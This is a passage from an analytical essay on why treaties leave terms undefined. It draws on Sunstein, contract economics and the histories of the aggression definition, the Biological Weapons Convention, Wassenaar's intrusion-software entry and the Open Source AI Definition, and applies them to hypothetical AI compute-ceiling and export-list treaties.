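A sceptic could conclude more generally that if two governments want different outcomes and neither gives way, any text they both accept must leave the outcome open. Their agreement would then last only until somebody has to apply the text.

One government may accept a definition it dislikes in return for a narrower penalty or a longer deadline, so the sceptic's assumption that neither will give way is weak. The hard case may also never arise, or it may arise when the governments have changed and nobody feels strongly about it. So some postponed disputes do disappear. The sceptic is right about the rest, but postponing them wasn't necessarily a mistake.

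In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends agreements that leave deep questions unsettled. He describes people in legal disputes who agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. If they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. He thinks such agreements help keep society stable and let people with different convictions show each other respect.

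People who want a public register of large data centres for different reasons could still agree on what operators must report. A US official might want it to help catch smugglers, a minister from a poorer country might want evidence that rich countries hold most of the chips, and an environmental campaigner might want figures on electricity. If they first had to agree on what makes concentration dangerous, there would probably be no register. But if somebody later proposes adding the names of tenants, the official will want them and the campaigner may not care, and the register gives no basis for deciding between them.

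People with very different views can also agree on abstract formulations such as freedom of speech, which helps them adopt a constitution (Sunstein, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, 2007). Diplomats who do this on purpose call it constructive ambiguity. The usual example is UN Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967, which called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel pointed out that the English text has no "the" before "territories", so it might keep some of them. Arab governments could point to the French text, where "des territoires" is easier to read as meaning all of them. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, and governments still disagree about what it requires.

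The register's supporters agree on what will happen, even though they have different reasons for wanting it. The governments that accepted Resolution 242 agreed on its wording but not on what should happen. Agreement on wording alone leaves much more to dispute, although it may be the only kind available during a war.

### What economists say about incomplete contracts

Economists have a less political reason for leaving terms open. It costs time and money to agree in advance on every situation that might arise, and most of those situations never will. Let c be the cost of settling a case now, p the probability that it arises while the agreement lasts, and d the cost of settling it if it does. The parties save by leaving it open when

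p × d < c.

Suppose negotiators can think of 40 doubtful cases under a treaty on AI transfers, each of which would take five days to settle now. Four have an 80 per cent chance of arising, and the other 36 have a 10 per cent chance. The table gives the expected days spent on them, now and later.

| Approach | If a tribunal can settle a case in 20 days | If settling a case takes 200 days of consensus talks |
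|---|---|---|
| Settle all 40 now | 200 | 200 |
| Settle none now | 136 | 1,360 |
| Settle only the four likely cases now | 92 | 740 |

The negotiators should settle only the four likely cases if a tribunal can decide the rest, but every case they can think of if there is no tribunal. A court can usually settle disputes over a commercial contract, whereas many international agreements have no such body. A diplomat who cites the economics of contracts to defend a vague treaty therefore needs to say who will decide the cases it leaves open.

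If a shared definition leaves a case open, somebody will still decide it. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when a contract doesn't cover a situation, the asset's owner decides, and that the other party will invest less if it expects those decisions to hurt it. If a treaty on chips doesn't define "peaceful use", the exporting government can still refuse to license a shipment. An importing country that expects such refusals might not build the data centre, or might try to make its own chips.

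Delaying a definition is also more attractive if the parties expect to learn something and can undo whatever happens in the meantime. Two governments could leave "large data centre" vague in a reporting scheme for two years, see what operators report and then choose a threshold. An operator who misread the term could file a late report. But a developer that interprets a vague term in its own favour and publishes its model's weights can't recall the copies.

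Postponing a dispute may benefit one side too much. During talks on a ceiling for compute, the largest owner can keep buying chips, so each year of delay gives it more to lose from an agreement. Vague terms are also a poor basis for punishment, because people need to know beforehand what the law forbids. They work badly in emergencies too, because an official who can't tell whether a cyberattack is an "AI incident" has no time to wait for a working group to decide.

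### Four texts and what happened to them

The history of four earlier texts helps to show which disagreements a definition can end.

| | Aggression (1974) | Biological weapons (1972) | Intrusion software (2013) | Open-source AI (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the text fixed | A general description and seven listed acts | A ban on transfer for weapons and a duty of exchange for peaceful uses | An entry on an export control list | What developers must release to use the name |
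| Which disagreement ended | Whether the UN should define aggression | Whether members may possess or supply such weapons | Whether reporting a software flaw needs a licence, but only after revision | Very little outside the body that wrote it |
| Which one moved, and where | Who can be put on trial, to the rules of a court | Which sales are peaceful, to exporters' licensing offices | Who may buy spyware, to national governments | Whether training data must be public, to rival groups and EU law |
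| How long the text lasted | Over 50 years, with the list reused in 2010 | Over 50 years without amendment | Four years before its main revision | Critics were seeking its repeal within months |

#### Aggression

Governments tried and failed to define aggression under the League of Nations. Wilmshurst's *Definition of Aggression* describes the UN's later attempts. A rapporteur for its International Law Commission concluded that aggression "by its very essence, is not susceptible of definition", and three special committees couldn't agree on a text. A fourth reached consensus in 1974.

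The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) describes aggression as one state's use of armed force against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN Charter. It lists seven acts, including invasion, bombardment, port blockades and the sending of armed bands. But the Security Council can decide that a listed act wasn't aggression, for instance because it wasn't grave enough, or that an unlisted act was. Another article protects the right of peoples under colonial rule to "struggle" for self-determination, without specifying whether they may use force.

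Some compromises appear only outside the definition. Landlocked countries wanted "blockade" to include cutting off their routes to the sea. Instead, they got a note in a committee's report saying that the definition didn't justify blocking those routes. Several governments also recorded their own interpretations when they accepted the text.

According to Wilmshurst, the Security Council had scarcely used the definition by 2008, although its main purpose was to guide the Council. Courts found it more useful. In 1986, the International Court of Justice decided in Nicaragua's case against the United States that the definition's paragraph on armed bands reflected customary law.

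The 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court named aggression as a crime but left its definition and the rules on jurisdiction for later, according to the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap* (2025). Members agreed on both in Kampala, Uganda. The Review Conference of the Rome Statute's *The crime of aggression* (2010) repeats the seven acts from 1974 and adds that only someone able to direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime. The act must also be a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale. If a president orders a warship to sink one foreign patrol boat, that may be a listed act of aggression but not a crime for which the court could convict her.

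Governments accepted this definition of aggression along with rules that could keep their own leaders out of the International Criminal Court. A member can opt out by making a declaration. The court also can't try aggression by a non-member's nationals or on its territory unless the Security Council refers the case. By July 2025, only 49 of the court's 125 members had ratified the amendments, and the court hadn't investigated anyone for aggression, according to the Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025).

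Five countries proposed that the court should be able to act if either the country where the crime happened or the accused person's country had accepted its jurisdiction. Many members supported closing what they saw as a gap, while others defended the balance struck in Kampala. The members postponed the proposal to a special session in 2029. In *Outcome of the Special Session* (2025), GIPA, which campaigned for the change, blames France, the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand and Japan for blocking progress. The governments on both sides had accepted the same definition, so their dispute was about whose leaders the court should be able to try.

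Russia's invasion of Ukraine made that dispute urgent. Russia isn't a member of the court and can veto a Security Council referral, so Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed in 2025 to create a special tribunal. The Council of Europe's *About the Special Tribunal* describes its definition as based on the one from Kampala, but the drafters knew which war the judges would consider and adjusted the wording to it. International Law Blog's *The Crime of Aggression* (2025) points out that the tribunal's statute mentions the 1974 resolution without including its list of acts. The statute also directs judges to take account of all relevant General Assembly resolutions on Ukraine, and the Assembly had already called the invasion aggression.

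#### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) notes in *Biological Weapons Convention* that an earlier treaty had prohibited only the use of such weapons. The new one also prohibited their development and possession. Article I defines the forbidden agents by purpose, as types and quantities with no peaceful justification. Article III forbids members to transfer them "to any recipient whatsoever" or to help any state make them. Article X gives members a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes.

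A 500-litre fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. It isn't designed for hostile use, so Article III doesn't forbid its sale as such, but it does forbid helping a weapons programme by selling it one. If the buyer is an honest vaccine institute, Article X supports the sale. Whether the sale is allowed therefore depends on the buyer's intent, which the convention has no inspectors to check.

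As Grossman and Hart would predict, the exporter's government decides which transfers to allow. Since the early 1990s, the Australia Group, an informal group made up mostly of wealthy exporters, has listed biological agents and equipment, including fermenters, for which its members agree to require export licenses. Members regard these controls as a way to carry out Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention. Iran and other developing countries have long complained that the controls violate Article X.

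Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to write a protocol on inspections in the 1990s. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* lists export controls among the basic issues on which they struggled to agree. Their views still diverged widely in early 2001, and the United States rejected the draft that July. In 2022, fifty years after the original text, the members created another working group, whose subjects included cooperation under Article X.

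Postponement was probably still the right choice in 1972. If the negotiators had insisted on agreeing which fermenters were safe to sell, they might not have got the ban on possession. The convention's worst failure was that the Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which broke Article I under any interpretation. More precise wording, on trade or anything else, wouldn't have stopped it, though inspections might have.

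#### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an export-control entry aimed at companies that sell spyware to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" roughly as software that can evade a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and that then takes or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. The entry controlled the tools for creating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. It didn't control the software itself, so it didn't apply to travellers just because their phones were infected.

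Security researchers objected that the part on technology described their ordinary work. If a Canadian finds a flaw in a German company's software, she may need to send the company working attack code and explain how she built it. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, even though its only purpose is to get the flaw fixed. In 2015, the US government proposed rules based on the entry and received hundreds of comments, many of them hostile. It dropped the proposal and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

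In 2017 the members narrowed the entry on tools to those for functions such as "command and control" of intrusion software, and exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The US version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The first definition had failed because attackers and defenders use much the same techniques. The exemptions worked better because they depended on the purpose of the exchange.

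Under the revision, each member still makes its own licensing decisions about who may buy spyware. Israel, where the spyware company NSO Group is based, isn't a member. When the United States added NSO to the Entity List in November 2021, its officials had to decide that the company itself was dangerous, which they couldn't have derived from any definition of intrusion software.

#### Open-source AI

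The Open Source Initiative, a US non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It doesn't have to release all the data, so a hospital could call its model open source without publishing its patients' records.

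Meta, whose Llama models didn't qualify under the definition, denied that there was a single definition of open-source AI. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free software projects, complained that the Initiative's definition was too weak because it didn't require the training data. By early 2025 some critics were standing for the Initiative's board and calling for the definition's repeal.

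Of the four cases, the dispute over "open source" AI is the closest to Gallie's. "Open source" is a term of praise, and the Initiative and the Conservancy both appeal to the free software tradition. In that tradition, developers share a program in the form that programmers prefer to modify, its source code. With an AI model, some engineers prefer to adjust the weights, while others say that they can't properly study or change a model without its data. Researchers could test how much people can change a model without the data. But even if people can make most of the changes they want, the parties would still have to decide how much the remaining changes matter.

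Legal benefits give companies a further reason to care how "open source" is defined. The EU AI Act exempts developers of some open-source models from certain documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. To qualify, a model must have a free and open-source licence and public weights, among other conditions, but its full training code can stay secret. A model with public weights and secret training code could therefore qualify for the exemption and still fail the Open Source Initiative's test. A company that mainly wants the exemption has much more reason to lobby the EU than to argue with the Initiative.

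### A ceiling on compute shares

Suppose a treaty bars any company from owning more than 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, counted in H100-equivalents. If the parties have reliable data, the treaty would end disputes about whether a company is over the limit. It might also help a start-up that wants more sellers to choose from.

A ceiling on each company's share of compute wouldn't help a minister who worries that the US government could cut off her country's access. If the five American companies with 71 per cent of tracked compute had equal shares, all five would comply with the ceiling and still answer to the US government. Compliance also wouldn't show whether a university can afford chips or whether anyone can challenge a cloud company's decisions.

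Companies would soon test what "owning" means. A company with 24 per cent could sell a quarter of its chips to an investment fund and rent them back. It would then own 18 per cent but control as much as before. Negotiators should decide in advance how to treat likely cases such as this one, subsidiaries and joint ventures.

A ceiling on shares would age better than a fixed limit on training compute, because faster chips add to the total as well as to each company's holding. The unit could still cause trouble. Suppose a company owns 18 per cent by 8-bit speed, and developers switch to 4-bit arithmetic. If its chips are three times as fast at the new arithmetic and everyone else's are twice as fast, its share becomes

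(18 × 3) / (18 × 3 + 82 × 2) ≈ 25 per cent.

A change in the unit used to measure compute could put a country over the treaty's ceiling even if it bought no more chips. The treaty should therefore specify who can change the unit and what vote is required. If changes required consensus, any government whose companies benefited from the old unit could block a new one.

### A list of forbidden transfers

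A second treaty might forbid members to send listed items to certain recipients without permission. Its list might have separate entries for chips above a stated performance level, the weights of models with dangerous capabilities, and model answers collected to train a competing model.

The entry for chips would settle most disputes between exporters and customs officers, because engineers can measure a chip's speed. Renting the same chips over the internet would remain in dispute unless the entry addressed it. The entry for weights would need a test and somebody to run it. A developer that had just judged its own model to be below the threshold would be an awkward choice to run the test, but a government laboratory might ask for secrets that a foreign developer would refuse to share.

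The entry for answers would be the hardest to apply. A million answers about programming, like the fermenter, can be used for a harmless purpose or a forbidden one, and the seller may not know which. The experience with intrusion software suggests that an entry this broad would also cover safety researchers, who collect answers in bulk to find out what a model can do. It would be much easier to write an exemption for them at the start than to negotiate one after four years of complaints.

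| Dispute | Would the ceiling end it? | Would the list end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this company own too much compute? | Yes, for the treaty's purposes | No |
| Does this shipment of chips need permission? | No | Yes, if the chips are listed |
| Is renting chips a transfer? | No | Only if an entry covers it |
| Is this model's capability dangerous? | No | Only if the parties trust the test |
| Could a foreign government cut off our supply? | No | No, and it might gain another reason to do so |
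| Is the present distribution of compute fair? | No | No |

Countries that buy most of their chips would probably want something like Article X in return for accepting the list. If so, the negotiators should include a way to reconcile the two promises. They could require an exporting government to explain each refusal within a fixed period and let the buyer's government appeal to a panel. The exporters might reject a panel that could overrule them on national security, but then the buyers would know before signing that the exporters intended to keep the decision for themselves.
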